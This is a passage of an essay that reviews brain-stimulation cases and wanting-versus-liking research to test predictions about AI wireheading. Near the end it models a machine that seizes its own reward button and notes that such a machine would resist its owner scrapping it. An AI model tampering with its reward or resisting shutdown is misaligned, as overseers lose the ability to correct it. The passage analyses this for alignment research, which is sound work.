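Heath's best-known patient is called B-19 in his papers. Moan and Heath (1972) report in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he was 24 and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression before doctors found that he also had epilepsy. Heath wrote that B-19 had lived as a vagrant for three years and experimented with drugs. The patient was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part.

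Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual, at a time when American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder. A journalist suggested in the 1970s that B-19 had agreed in return for leniency over the drug charge. John Goethe, a former colleague of Heath's who knew B-19, disputes this in Colvile (2016), *The man who fried gay people's brains*, and says B-19 had approached Heath for help.

Heath gave him a push-button device for limited periods. It could stimulate several parts of his brain, but he soon concentrated on the septal area. Scientific American's *Bizarre brain implant experiment sought to cure homosexuality* quotes counts from one of Heath's 1972 papers of 1,200, 1,500 and 900 presses in three sessions. The first of these sessions lasted three hours. If the others did too, he pressed between 300 and 500 times an hour, or about once every seven seconds in the fastest session.

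Later accounts often make him sound more frantic than he was. Hooper and Teresi write that he pressed about 1,500 times an hour, or once every 2.4 seconds, but this appears to be a session total misremembered as an hourly rate. He actually pressed far more slowly than the most driven of Olds's rats, and at most half as fast as Olds's rat with a septal electrode. The comparison is rough because the number of presses also depends on how much current each press delivers.

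B-19 said that the stimulation made him feel pleasure, alertness, warmth toward others and sexual arousal. He protested every time the staff took the device away. Moan and Heath wrote of "an almost overwhelming euphoria" and said that they had to disconnect him "despite his vigorous protests". BLTC's advocacy website reproduces the passage on its page *Dr Robert Heath*.

While B-19 had the button, he worked for the stimulation and objected to losing it, as redirection predicts. But he was a patient on a ward with little else to do, so he gave up very little for it. Rossi and Stutz's rats had to choose between the current and their only meal of the day. The staff also ended each of B-19's sessions, so nobody found out whether he would have slowed down by himself, as the septal rat did when it had the lever all day.

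B-19's later life is no clearer. Heath used the stimulation to arouse him, paid a woman to have sex with him, and claimed that B-19 later had a ten-month relationship with a married woman. In an interview, Heath described him as exclusively heterosexual, although Heath's paper with Moan says that B-19 had since had sex with men twice, for money. Goethe remembers a man who wasn't much interested in sex with anyone, drifted from job to job and was unhappy about many things. In Colvile's account, neither Heath nor Goethe mentions B-19 trying to get the button back. If he lost interest in it after leaving the hospital, he resembled the rat that pressed a few more times after the current stopped and then went to sleep.

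### Whether to believe Heath

The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein criticised the Tulane work in his 1973 book *Brain Control*, objecting that Heath ran no proper controls and read what he wanted into his data. He later told Colvile that Heath had always been after spectacular results and never looked for other explanations for them. People had also told Valenstein that many patients got no real pleasure from the stimulation and pressed the button only because they thought Heath wanted them to.

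Heath's patients had acted the way he expected before. In 1956 he announced that he had found a substance, which he called taraxein, in the blood of people with schizophrenia, and that volunteers who received it developed symptoms of the illness for a few hours. Other laboratories couldn't find it. James Eaton, a colleague who saw a demonstration fail in front of visitors, realised that patients were acting mad because they could tell Heath expected it. When other doctors gave them the substance, they behaved as usual.

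B-19 pressed the button 1,500 times and reportedly complained when the session ended. This is a fair reason to think he wanted the current and wasn't just trying to please Heath, though the only evidence of the complaints is Heath and Moan's own account. The staff could have tested this by disconnecting the button without telling him. Stopping within a few minutes would have suggested that he was pressing for the current, while continuing for an hour would have suggested that he was pressing because Heath expected him to.

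Other stories about Tulane deserve even less trust. Harry Bailey, an Australian doctor who had worked there briefly, said patients walked around pressing their buttons and having continuous orgasms, but Colvile points out that he said this decades later, in a long and drunken speech. Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, thinks critics have judged Heath by the standards of a later time, according to History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim of Presentism?*. That may partly defend his ethics, but it doesn't excuse the missing controls, which Valenstein complained about while Heath was still running the department.

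### The woman with the dial

The strongest evidence for redirection comes from a pain clinic and is independent of Heath's work. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals to the cortex. She had lived with severe back and leg pain since damaging a spinal disc. According to *The Erotic Button*, a popular retelling of the case by Chemical Mind, the treatments that had failed included drugs, acupuncture, spinal surgery and cutting some of the nerve fibres that carry pain. An earlier electrode elsewhere in the thalamus had helped for about six months and then stopped working.

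Her new electrode was in an area that relays touch, temperature and pain from the body, and she controlled the strength of the current with a dial. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations, which became stronger if she left the current on at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. She kept doing this even though the bursts never brought her to orgasm and caused episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

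Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* quotes the paper's description of what followed. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times, she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. In the two years before the report, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, went through periods of compulsive water drinking and became almost completely inactive.

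The patient had agreed to the implant to be free of pain. According to Chemical Mind, the pain came back within months, and her use of the stimulator increased after that. So she was no longer using it mainly for pain relief. This is hard to explain if she had kept her earlier goals and fitted a new pleasure around them.

The tampering is even more telling, and it is the sort of behavior that redirection predicts. B-19 could only protest when the staff took his button away, but this woman had the device at home and tried to get past the limit that its makers or her doctors had set.

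Her requests for help don't fit redirection well. Someone who cared only about the stimulation would have little reason to hand over the stimulator. She might want a break to make the next session feel stronger, but pleading with relatives would be an odd way to arrange that. More likely, she still cared about her family or her health, and could act on this as long as the stimulator was within reach. Once it was gone, she wanted it back more than she wanted to be rid of it. On Byrnes's account of the brain, we would expect this kind of conflict, because a strong reward can become more compelling without erasing what a person cared about before.

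She was anxious and put most of her effort into the dial, still trying to turn the current up, though she might have seemed idle to a visitor. This makes her more like the rats that missed their meals. Her inactivity doesn't support the idleness prediction, because Bach's idle agent is satisfied and she was not.

Part of the inactivity may also have been physical. Portenoy and colleagues tested her with the current on and found that it weakened and numbed the left side of her body and made her worse at verbal tasks, though better at spatial ones. Chemical Mind reports that her IQ also fell from 99 around the time of the operation to 88 three years later, and that her memory score fell from the mid-90s to 64. Switching on the stimulator raised the memory score to 73. Nobody can tell from one patient how much of this decline came from the current rather than from pain, medication or two years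 of doing very little.

Her history of drug dependence limits what we can conclude from her case. Geek on Acid's *Woman addicted to brain implant* (2009) mentions heavy addiction to opioid painkillers and alcohol, and Chemical Mind says that before the implant, only methadone, itself an opioid, kept her functioning. She may have been unusually vulnerable to anything that offered quick relief or excitement.

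The other is the position of the electrode, which was in a relay for bodily sensations and not in the reward circuit as anatomists usually draw it. The current may have created a powerful sensation that her reward circuit then responded to in the normal way. In that case, the button gave her an unlimited supply of a rewarding sensation, not control of the reward signal itself. The current could also have spread to other areas, especially at full strength, and her brain scans showed changes on both sides. Either way, her behaviour shows how far one immediate reward can push out everything else, but she may not have had direct access to the reward signal.

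Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One patient is enough to show that such addiction is possible. There is no published follow-up, so we don't know whether anyone permanently took the stimulator away or, if they did, whether she recovered.

### Switching on and off

A milder case appeared twenty years later. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, diDonato and colleagues, 2006), a short letter, describes a man who had an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus to treat his movement symptoms. He discovered that switching the stimulator off and on again gave him a "morphine-like" sensation, and, according to Mind Hacks, he became quite fond of it. Morgan and colleagues suspected that the current was reaching nearby pathways involved in emotion and reward.

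Nothing in Mind Hacks' short account suggests that he neglected himself or his family. He seems to have had a pleasant habit, which is consistent with goal retention. But his device also gave him little scope for anything worse, because switching it off interrupted his Parkinson's treatment and clinics normally cap the current. He might have gone further if he had had a dial like the woman's.

Neither he nor the woman was content with a steady current. He switched his off and on, and she kept hers at 75% and added bursts. Based on the learning equation, one possible reason is that the brain comes to expect a current that is always on, so only a change produces a new surprise. Or nerve cells may simply respond less to a current that never varies. On either explanation, a person has to keep changing the current to keep the reward high, whereas the idleness prediction assumes they can set it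 to maximum once and then relax. Two patients are too few to establish this, but it may partly explain why stimulation that patients control themselves causes trouble that continuous stimulation doesn't.

### How many others had a control and were fine

Case reports show what can happen, but not how often. To estimate how often, we need to know how many people had similar control over a stimulator and used it without trouble. Pain patients are the obvious group to look at, because surgeons gave them implants for long-term use and the woman with the dial was one of them.

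A 1980 report, *Thalamic stimulation for neuropathic pain*, covers patients with electrodes in the same sensory part of the thalamus as hers. Fourteen of them got enough relief in a trial period for the surgeons to implant a complete system. At the time of the report, twelve were still getting full or partial relief from regular stimulation. In one of the other two, the pain had disappeared, apparently by itself, and the other had lost the electrode after it slipped out of the thalamus twice. Compulsive use is not among the reported outcomes.

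This is reassuring, but fourteen is a small number. Suppose that a proportion p of all such patients would become compulsive users. The chance of finding none among n patients is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 14 patients, the chance of seeing no compulsive users stays above 5% until the true rate reaches about 19%, so a group that size could contain none even if the rate were one in six. If there were no cases among 30 patients, the 19% limit would fall to about 10%, and with none among 100 it would fall to about 3%. To be fairly sure that the rate was below 1%, surgeons would need to follow about 300 patients and find no cases.

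The calculation also assumes that the surgeons would have noticed. They were measuring pain relief, so they might have counted a patient who used the stimulator for ten hours a day as a regular user. Patients might not have mentioned it either, especially if the sensations were sexual. The woman with the dial did tell her clinicians about her sensations soon after the operation, and according to Chemical Mind nobody was alarmed.

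Published case reports distort the picture in the other direction, because doctors are much more likely to write up a patient with an ulcerated finger than one who uses the stimulator without trouble. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients with home stimulators use them compulsively, and that doctors publish case reports on half of those 10 but only 2% of the other 990. Readers will find 5 reports of compulsive use and about 20 of ordinary use, and might conclude that a fifth of patients become addicted, when the real figure is 1%. These numbers are made up, but the direction of the error isn't in doubt. Series such as the 1980 report are much less prone to it, because they include uneventful cases as well as dramatic ones.

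Heath's programme might have provided better figures than either. His belt-worn stimulators counted every press at every site, so the department at some point had records of how much each of these patients stimulated themselves. Published accounts focus on a few of them, and B-19 may have been typical or the most extreme. Tulane still holds Heath's archives but refused to let Colvile see them, as it has refused others.

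### People who felt bad already

Hooper and Teresi asked Heath whether people were as compulsive as the rats that stimulated themselves until they passed out. He said no, explaining that people don't stimulate themselves constantly when they feel good, and that the current only has a big effect when people are depressed. Colvile notes that Heath had also acknowledged in print that septal stimulation tended to amplify existing feelings and did much less for people who were already contented. Heath had reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients sometimes pressed the button frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

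Heath's record means his general statements need care, but this one is more believable than most because it went against his interest. He had spent his career promoting the septal area as the brain's pleasure centre, yet he told two journalists that stimulating it did little for happy people. His statement also fits the cases, since B-19 was suicidally depressed and the woman with the dial had been in pain for years. But everyone who received a stimulator was ill, so Heath had few contented people to compare them with. The pain patients in the 1980 series had also suffered badly, and nothing in their results suggests that they lost control. Feeling bad may make heavy use more likely, but it isn't enough to cause it.

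If Heath was right, these cases probably exaggerate how tempting a button would be to a healthy person with a job and a family they enjoyed, who would gain less from pressing it and have more to lose. Such a person might still find it hard to stop after a few tries, as the woman choosing between an electrode and an evening with her family suggested. No one has run the experiment, because surgeons need a medical reason to open someone's skull. BLTC, whose website is sympathetic to wireheading, says that no surgeon offers implants for pleasure.

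## Whether stimulation produces pleasure, desire or relief

When a patient presses a button 1,500 times, the current may be giving him pleasure, an urge to press again, or relief from something unpleasant such as pain or despair. We can't tell which from the number of presses, but the answer affects which prediction a case supports. Stimulation would have to produce a satisfying pleasure to cause idleness, while a recurring urge would be enough to cause redirection. Relief can leave people free to return to their earlier goals.

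### Heath's two patients

Heath's finding that people sometimes stimulate their own brains for reasons other than pleasure came from only two patients, whom he described in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. José Delgado, a physiologist who also put electrodes in patients, described what seem to be the same two people in a 1969 text reproduced on HedWeb.

One was the man with narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day. He said the septal button, his favourite, made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached it, though, and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a practical reason to use it.

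All three motives could have led this man to press the button, and his counter would have included the presses from each in a single total. Staying awake also helps with almost anything else a person wants to do. If he pressed the button to stay awake through a conversation, he was using the current to serve a goal he already had.

Delgado writes that the other patient, who had epilepsy, enjoyed septal stimulation, pressed the septal button most, and often had sexual thoughts while doing so. This is hard to reconcile with Heath's conclusion, because a patient who mostly presses the button they enjoy is weak evidence that people press for other reasons. Either Heath based his conclusion on the man with narcolepsy or Delgado's summary leaves something out.

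Delgado also reports results from 643 electrode contacts tested in 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. Stimulation at 360 contacts made patients feel relaxed, well or a little sleepy. At 31, they were in a distinctly good mood and sometimes wanted more, and at 8 they laughed out loud and wanted more. About 200 contacts produced unpleasant feelings such as fear or sadness, and 38 gave mixed results.

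The current made patients feel good at hundreds of contacts, but there were only three where they enjoyed it, said they were completely satisfied and wanted no more for a while. The doctors were sorting moods into rough categories, so small differences between the groups mean little, but this difference is large. Bach's idle agent would need a contact like one of those three, and even there the satisfaction eventually wore off.

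### How wanting and liking come apart

Liking a reward is the pleasure of having it, and wanting it is the pull toward it. Until the late 1980s, the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan assumed that the two always went together, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), but their experiments on rats changed their minds.

Rats can't report how much they like a taste, so researchers judge liking from their facial expressions. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape or shake their heads at bitter ones. Hungry animals respond differently to the same taste than full ones do, so these expressions are more than fixed reflexes. Researchers measure wanting by how an animal acts toward the reward, such as how much it eats or how hard it works to get it.

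Berridge's group destroyed nearly all the dopamine cells in some rats, leaving about 1% of the normal amount of dopamine. The rats no longer tried to eat, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the group put sugar in their mouths. The group had first expected that rats without dopamine would stop enjoying sugar.

Berridge then worked with Elliot Valenstein, the critic of Heath's research, on rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Stimulating this area also makes rats eat, and one explanation was that it made food taste better. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that the stimulated rats ate at least four times as much as normal but showed no more signs of liking the food. If anything, they seemed to like it less, gaping and shaking their heads at pure sugar as if it had turned bitter.

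Raising liking takes a more precise intervention. In one part of the rat's nucleus accumbens, about a cubic millimetre in size, injecting an opioid doubles the lip-licking that sugar produces. Berridge calls such places hedonic hotspots. Injecting a dopamine-boosting drug there makes the rat want more food without liking it more. Further back in the nucleus accumbens, the opioid halves the signs of liking but increases the urge to eat as much as it does in the hotspot. Damage to another hotspot, at the rear of the neighbouring ventral pallidum, removes liking, and the rat reacts to sugar with disgust.

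A rat's tongue movements are only indirect evidence about what people mean by pleasure, but later studies asked people directly. Drugs that block dopamine reduced how much volunteers said they wanted more cocaine or food, but not how much they said they liked it. A surge of dopamine from levodopa didn't raise people's ratings of pleasure. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do.

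An agent can work hard for something without enjoying it. Berridge also distinguishes this kind of wanting, which can arise as a sudden urge, from deliberate desire, such as the wish to finish a degree. The two usually support each other, but an urge can conflict with a plan the person still endorses. A person's prior goals are closer to deliberate desires, so strong wanting can stop someone from pursuing a goal they still have.

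### Wanting that grows with use

In 1993, Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction. Their theory, incentive sensitisation, is that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it. Each dose releases more dopamine than before, and the cells that receive the dopamine become more responsive. The person may also develop tolerance to the drug's pleasant effects, so that they want the drug more even though they like it less.

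Tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitisation while someone keeps taking the drug. After the person stops, tolerance and withdrawal fade, but sensitisation grows over the following weeks and can last for years. The craving it produces comes and goes with cues rather than being constant. When experimenters injected amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, dopamine stayed high for an hour, but the rat's efforts to get sugar rose steeply only when it received a cue for sugar, and faded within about a minute after the cue ended. A sensitised person might therefore feel safe for most of the day, then feel an overwhelming urge when passing a particular bar.

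The main rival theory is that addicted people feel worse than others when they aren't taking the drug, and take it mostly to get relief and feel normal. Berridge objects that addiction often outlasts withdrawal. He also points to people who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease and begin to gamble or shop compulsively. These patients have no drug habit to withdraw from, and they don't typically report intense pleasure either.

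This evidence strongly supports the idea that wanting can grow without liking, but it supports more weakly the idea that this happens in every addiction. People vary greatly in how easily they become sensitised, and relief may matter more soon after someone gives up a drug than a year later. If electrical stimulation can also sensitise people, that would help explain why the woman with the dial stimulated herself more and more, but nobody measured how much she enjoyed it over time.

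### Did the early electrodes cause pleasure?

Berridge and Kringelbach think that most of the famous "pleasure electrodes" made people and animals want things without giving them much pleasure. They acknowledge that rats' reactions to sugar don't settle this, because the current might have felt good in itself without improving the taste of food, so they went back to the reports on human patients.

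Some of those patients got sudden urges, such as to have sex or to drink, from the same electrodes they pressed for. Berridge and Kringelbach also suggest that someone might call such a state pleasant because, if the people and things around you all become more attractive and you feel a strong pull to engage with them, you could easily mistake that for euphoria. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* concludes more cautiously that stimulation "may merely precipitate craving". Olds, who had called the sites pleasure centres in 1956, wrote in his last publication that the question was still open.

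The man with narcolepsy fits this reading well. He felt he was always approaching something and never reaching it, which sounds more like desire than enjoyment. His experience wasn't unusual. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen, 2013) notes that in 1964 Heath described sexual arousal, but no orgasms, from septal stimulation in 54 patients.

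B-19 fits Berridge's theory less well. Moan and Heath also list relaxation and confidence among his responses, and people with a strong craving aren't usually relaxed. Berridge could reply that people often misjudge their own feelings, and he cites considerable evidence for this. But if we discount every report of pleasure and believe every report of frustration, no testimony could count against the theory.

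Part of the disagreement may come from the loose term "septal area". Heath used it for a region that included parts of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the hypothalamus. In rats, the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum contain hotspots for liking, but the known hotspot in the nucleus accumbens fills only about a tenth of that structure. "Septal" electrodes could therefore have stimulated quite different tissue in two patients, and one might have felt pleasure while the other felt mostly desire.

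Some electrodes almost certainly produce pleasure. One of Delgado's patients, an 11-year-old boy with epilepsy, talked with a friendly interviewer while a machine delivered five-second bursts of current to different points in a set order. He had been silent for five minutes when the current first reached a point on his left temporal lobe. He immediately said that he liked it and that they could keep him there longer. He said similar things after 8 of the 16 bursts at that point, but never during the 22 minutes when the current went to other points.

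Surbeck and colleagues describe an even more intense response in a 49-year-old woman whose epileptic seizures sometimes began with an orgasmic feeling. Five seconds of current in her left hippocampus, a part of the temporal lobe important for memory, produced the same feeling twice, and a weaker current on the right side also produced it. Each time, abnormal electrical activity then spread through neighbouring areas for 17 to 45 seconds, so the feeling probably came from a whole network rather than from the tissue at the electrode's tip.

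Neither patient had a button to trigger the stimulation. Both sites where stimulation felt pleasant were in the temporal lobe, well away from the medial forebrain bundle, where rats press fastest. We don't know whether the woman would have pressed a button thousands of times or stopped after one press. We would need to know this to tell redirection from idleness.

### Pressing to end something bad

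For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that all reward was a kind of relief. Food, for example, was rewarding because it reduced the unpleasant state of hunger. Self-stimulation experiments helped overturn this idea. Rats would work to receive pulses through an electrode, and when experimenters delivered the same pulses without requiring any work, the rats often began to eat, drink or mate. If reward were a reduction in hunger, pulses that made rats start eating should have been punishing.

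Berridge adds experiments in which animals got relief without the usual reward. In some studies, hungry rats that could press a lever to pump food straight into their stomachs did not press it at all. In others, they pressed for only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein went on eating their ordinary meals and became obese.

These results show that reward doesn't have to be relief, but they don't rule out that some people press a button for relief, because a patient who has been in pain for years is in a very different position from a hungry rat. Heath told Hooper and Teresi that septal stimulation had switched off severe pain from cancer and arthritis. His word alone is weak evidence, but Olds had concluded in 1958 that the brain's reward and punishment systems inhibit each other, so that rewards make animals less sensitive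 to pain. A single pulse could then be pleasant and relieve pain at the same time, and a contented person would get only the pleasure. That would help to explain Heath's remark that stimulation did little for people who already felt good.

Delgado mentions psychiatric patients who treated their own depression with portable stimulators, apparently with success. Patients seeking relief should have pressed more on bad days and stopped as their mood lifted, while those who wanted the stimulation itself would have kept pressing. The two groups could be distinguished with a counter like the one Heath used and a daily record of each patient's mood.

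### "Are wireheads happy?"

The distinction reached people interested in AI partly through the writer Scott Alexander, whose post *Are wireheads happy?* (2010) asks whether someone with an electrode in their reward circuit enjoys the stimulation. Alexander argues that getting upset when the device is taken away shows only how much they want it. Someone could have a black-market brain surgeon implant an electrode and gain only a desperate desire to keep the stimulation going.

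He gives everyday examples of the same gap. After one Pringle he badly wants a second, though his opinion of how they taste hasn't changed. He loved every minute he spent writing a novel but could rarely make himself start, and never got past the second chapter. He then discusses economists who infer what people value from what they choose. If a man works overtime to buy an iPhone and neglects his family, his choices may show what motivates him but not what he enjoys.

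Alexander oversimplifies the biology a little by treating dopamine as the chemical of wanting and opioids as the chemicals of liking. In most of the nucleus accumbens, opioids increase wanting but not liking. Whether his pessimistic prediction for wireheads came true would also depend on where the electrode was placed.

Several readers made this last point in their replies. One said that the interesting question is whether we should stimulate liking, so it doesn't matter much if present electrodes don't do that. Another expected that better technology would eventually produce love, tranquillity or a sense of accomplishment on demand. Alexander also agreed with a reader who objected that he had mixed up two meanings of "utility", which in decision theory is a number that represents a person's choices but for many moral philosophers means pleasure.

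The replies most relevant to goal retention came from people who had read research on happiness. One had learned that long walks and peaceful hobbies make people happier than demanding careers and children do, and still said, "I'd rather be given what I want than what would make me happy." Another had rearranged their life to follow such research, but had to struggle constantly against other desires. Both chose which of their motives to act on. Someone who can do that may turn down a button even if they expect it to feel wonderful.

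### Which of these is a machine's reward?

One commenter proposed that wanting corresponds to the reward an agent expects (V in the learning equation) and liking to the reward signal it actually gets (r). This has some appeal, because V determines what the agent chooses and r arrives when the agent gets the result.

But r doesn't have to be anything the agent enjoys, or even notices, because a training procedure can use it to adjust the agent's behaviour without showing it to the agent. A reward that people don't feel can also reinforce their behaviour. In one experiment that Berridge cites, cocaine users worked for a dose too weak to produce any noticeable effect, and chose it over salt water, although they reported no pleasure from it.

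Wanting doesn't match V very well either. Berridge's group taught rats that whenever a metal lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow. The rats hated it and shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it, before they had tasted the salt again.

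A simple learner couldn't do this. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −4, and salt would now give a reward of 6. With α at 0.5, one taste would raise the lever's value to 1, but before that taste the learner would keep avoiding it. To behave like the rats, a machine would have to predict that salt was coming and value the salt according to its new need. So human wanting changes faster than the equation suggests, and an electrode could create a strong urge without first teaching the person anything.

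The closest match for runaway wanting in a machine may come from interfering with r − V, the difference between actual and expected reward, which dopamine cells seem to track. If a button sets r to 2 and the learning rate α is 0.5, the value of pressing climbs from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and levels off at 2. If the button instead forces r − V to 2 regardless of V, each press adds 1 to the value of pressing, which reaches 10 after ten presses and keeps rising. The machine is drawn more strongly to the button with each press, even though no press delivers more than the last.

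Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that dopamine works mainly as a teaching signal, so the second button may not be a good model of addiction. They cite animals that learn about rewards without dopamine, and experiments in which extra dopamine did not reliably produce learning. The calculation holds for a machine whether or not they are right about the brain. What happens after the machine finds the button depends on which number the button changes.

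Relief also has a machine equivalent. Suppose we subtract 1 from every reward the sorting machine gets, which were 0.6 per step for sorting and 1 for pressing. Sorting now gives −0.4 per step and pressing gives 0, so with the same discount factor of 0.9, sorting forever is worth −4 and pressing forever is worth 0. The gap is still 4, so the machine still presses. But now suppose the owner threatens to scrap it, which ends all reward and so counts as 0. The original machine would lose 10 and so has reason to resist, while the new one would lose nothing. The new machine would resist only if the owner meant to remove the button and make it sort again.

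## What happens to mood and goals when doctors stimulate the reward circuit

Most people who have an electrode in their reward circuit today have never had a button to control it. They get the current without having to do anything for it, so they are the nearest human equivalent of Bach's AI after it has edited its own reward. They also can't increase the current themselves, so what they asked for matters as well as what they did.

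### A man who wanted to be a little happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier, and the stimulation had worked fairly well. When the stimulator's battery needed replacing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and had him rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one.

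| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts of stimulation, the patient broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, the ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer.

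The next day, before going home, the man said that he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and asked for a higher voltage. Synofzik refused. He explained that permanent rapture might not be healthy, because people need room for their mood to rise and fall and should be able to enjoy good events. The man gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups, but he soon stopped coming, and the doctors lost track of him.

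Synofzik published the case in 2012 with the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins. They argued that doctors don't have to go beyond the usual treatment settings just because a patient wants them to, as heart patients don't decide how to set their pacemakers. They didn't think using stimulation to make people happier was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it would do the person any good and that it was very expensive.

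Redirection predicts that someone who has experienced a much higher reward will try to get it back, and this man did ask for more. But he asked only to be a little happier, even though he had given 4 volts a perfect score, and he accepted the refusal, at least at the time. He may have kept his request small because he thought it was more likely to be granted, as a clever reward maximiser would. Frank wonders whether the man later found a doctor who would agree, but the man may just have been tired of hospitals.

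His ratings also show that more current doesn't always mean more reward. Bach's AI can set its reward to the maximum and leave it there, whereas this man would have passed the most rewarding setting if he had turned a dial all the way up. Stein and Ray's rats kept their current within a narrow band, perhaps for the same reason. So a person with this electrode might have stopped near 4 volts even without a doctor.

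### A patient who was happy but still ill

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2013) discusses a case that the Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys described to a newspaper. At one group of stimulator settings, a young woman with OCD suddenly felt very happy, although her compulsions were no weaker. She asked Denys to leave the settings as they were because she finally felt well. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the stimulator off.

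Denys probably didn't have to choose between a happy patient and one with no hope of improving, because he had good reason to think that other settings might help her. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD* (Dufault, Potvin and Patry, 2026) pooled the available studies and found that stimulation significantly reduces OCD symptoms and that the benefits last beyond a year.

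This woman had agreed to brain surgery to get rid of her compulsions. Once she felt happy, she was ready to keep settings that didn't reduce them. The idleness prediction depends on this kind of change, in which a satisfied agent stops caring about the job it set out to do. But she may have wanted to lose her compulsions mainly because they made her miserable, in which case the stimulation had already given her most of what she wanted. We would have learned more by seeing whether, during a month at home on those settings, she went back to her studies or a job, or stayed indoors, contentedly repeating her rituals.

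Schermer thinks Denys was probably right. In her view, feeling happy isn't enough for a good life if compulsions still keep someone from working or seeing friends. But she allows that a well-informed patient might prefer artificial happiness to realistic misery, and that it could be paternalistic to refuse them.

She also considers whether a wish formed under stimulation is really the person's own. She would accept it if the person understands where their new outlook came from and approves of it, though she would find it reassuring if they gave the same answer with the stimulator on and off. The answer with the stimulator off is more useful for learning about prior goals, since it comes from the person as they were before.

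### The cathedral and the bowling alley

Severe depression often stops people from pursuing things they used to care about, so patients who have it are a good test of whether stimulation brings old goals back. *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression* (Schlaepfer, Cohen et al., 2008) describes three patients who had electrodes put in the nucleus accumbens after drugs, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to help them. (Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure.) One was a 66-year-old woman, and the others were 37-year-old identical twins with economics degrees who had become ill before they could start work and lived with their parents. None of them could control the stimulator.

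About a minute after the current came on, one of the brothers remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its famous cathedral, and planned to go. He went the day after the operation. The woman said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime 12 years earlier. Neither noticed any change in their depression, so what they wanted to do had changed before they felt any better. Their wishes were fairly ordinary, hers a return to an old interest and his a new one that would occur to most visitors to Cologne.

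The team then varied the voltage without telling the patients or their raters the setting. On a standard depression scale, where higher scores are worse, the three patients averaged 33.7 before treatment, 24.7 after a blinded week with the current on, and 29.3 after a blinded week with it off. About half of the nine-point improvement therefore remained without the current. The average had been even lower, at 19.7, after an earlier week when the doctors were adjusting the settings, which suggests that hope played a part. But hope is unlikely to explain why two of the patients got so much worse during a planned four-week period without stimulation that the doctors had to cut it short.

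None of the three patients could tell whether the current was on, and all scored zero on a questionnaire about drug-like euphoria. Yet they received up to 4 or 5 volts in the same structure where 4 volts had made Synofzik's patient feel high. Schlaepfer worked on both papers, so the discrepancy probably doesn't come from two groups treating their patients differently. The contacts may have been in slightly different tissue, or the man's perfect score may have reflected a brief surge caused by the change in voltage.

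The title of Schlaepfer and colleagues' paper claims more than their measurements support. None of the individual rating items that they thought reflected anhedonia changed significantly. With only three patients, an effect would have had to be very large to reach significance, but without one, the claim about anhedonia depends mostly on the anecdotes about the cathedral and the bowling alley.

### Trials of stimulation for depression

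Stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where rats press a lever fastest to stimulate themselves, looked very effective against depression in early studies. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a 2025 review, describes the first study, in which the depression scores of six of seven patients fell by more than half within a week. All six were still doing well after 12 to 33 weeks, and four no longer counted as depressed. In Fenoy, Schulz and colleagues' *Deep brain stimulation of the “medial forebrain bundle”*, a report on an American team's first ten patients, the benefit lasted up to five years.

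Everyone in studies like these knows that the current is on. A fairer test is to operate on all the patients but leave some of the stimulators off (sham stimulation). The review *From lobotomy to connectomics* (2026) reports that a randomised trial of medial forebrain bundle stimulation found no difference between real and sham stimulation in the first two months, though many patients responded later. The review also describes interim results from a newer trial, FORESEE III, as promising.

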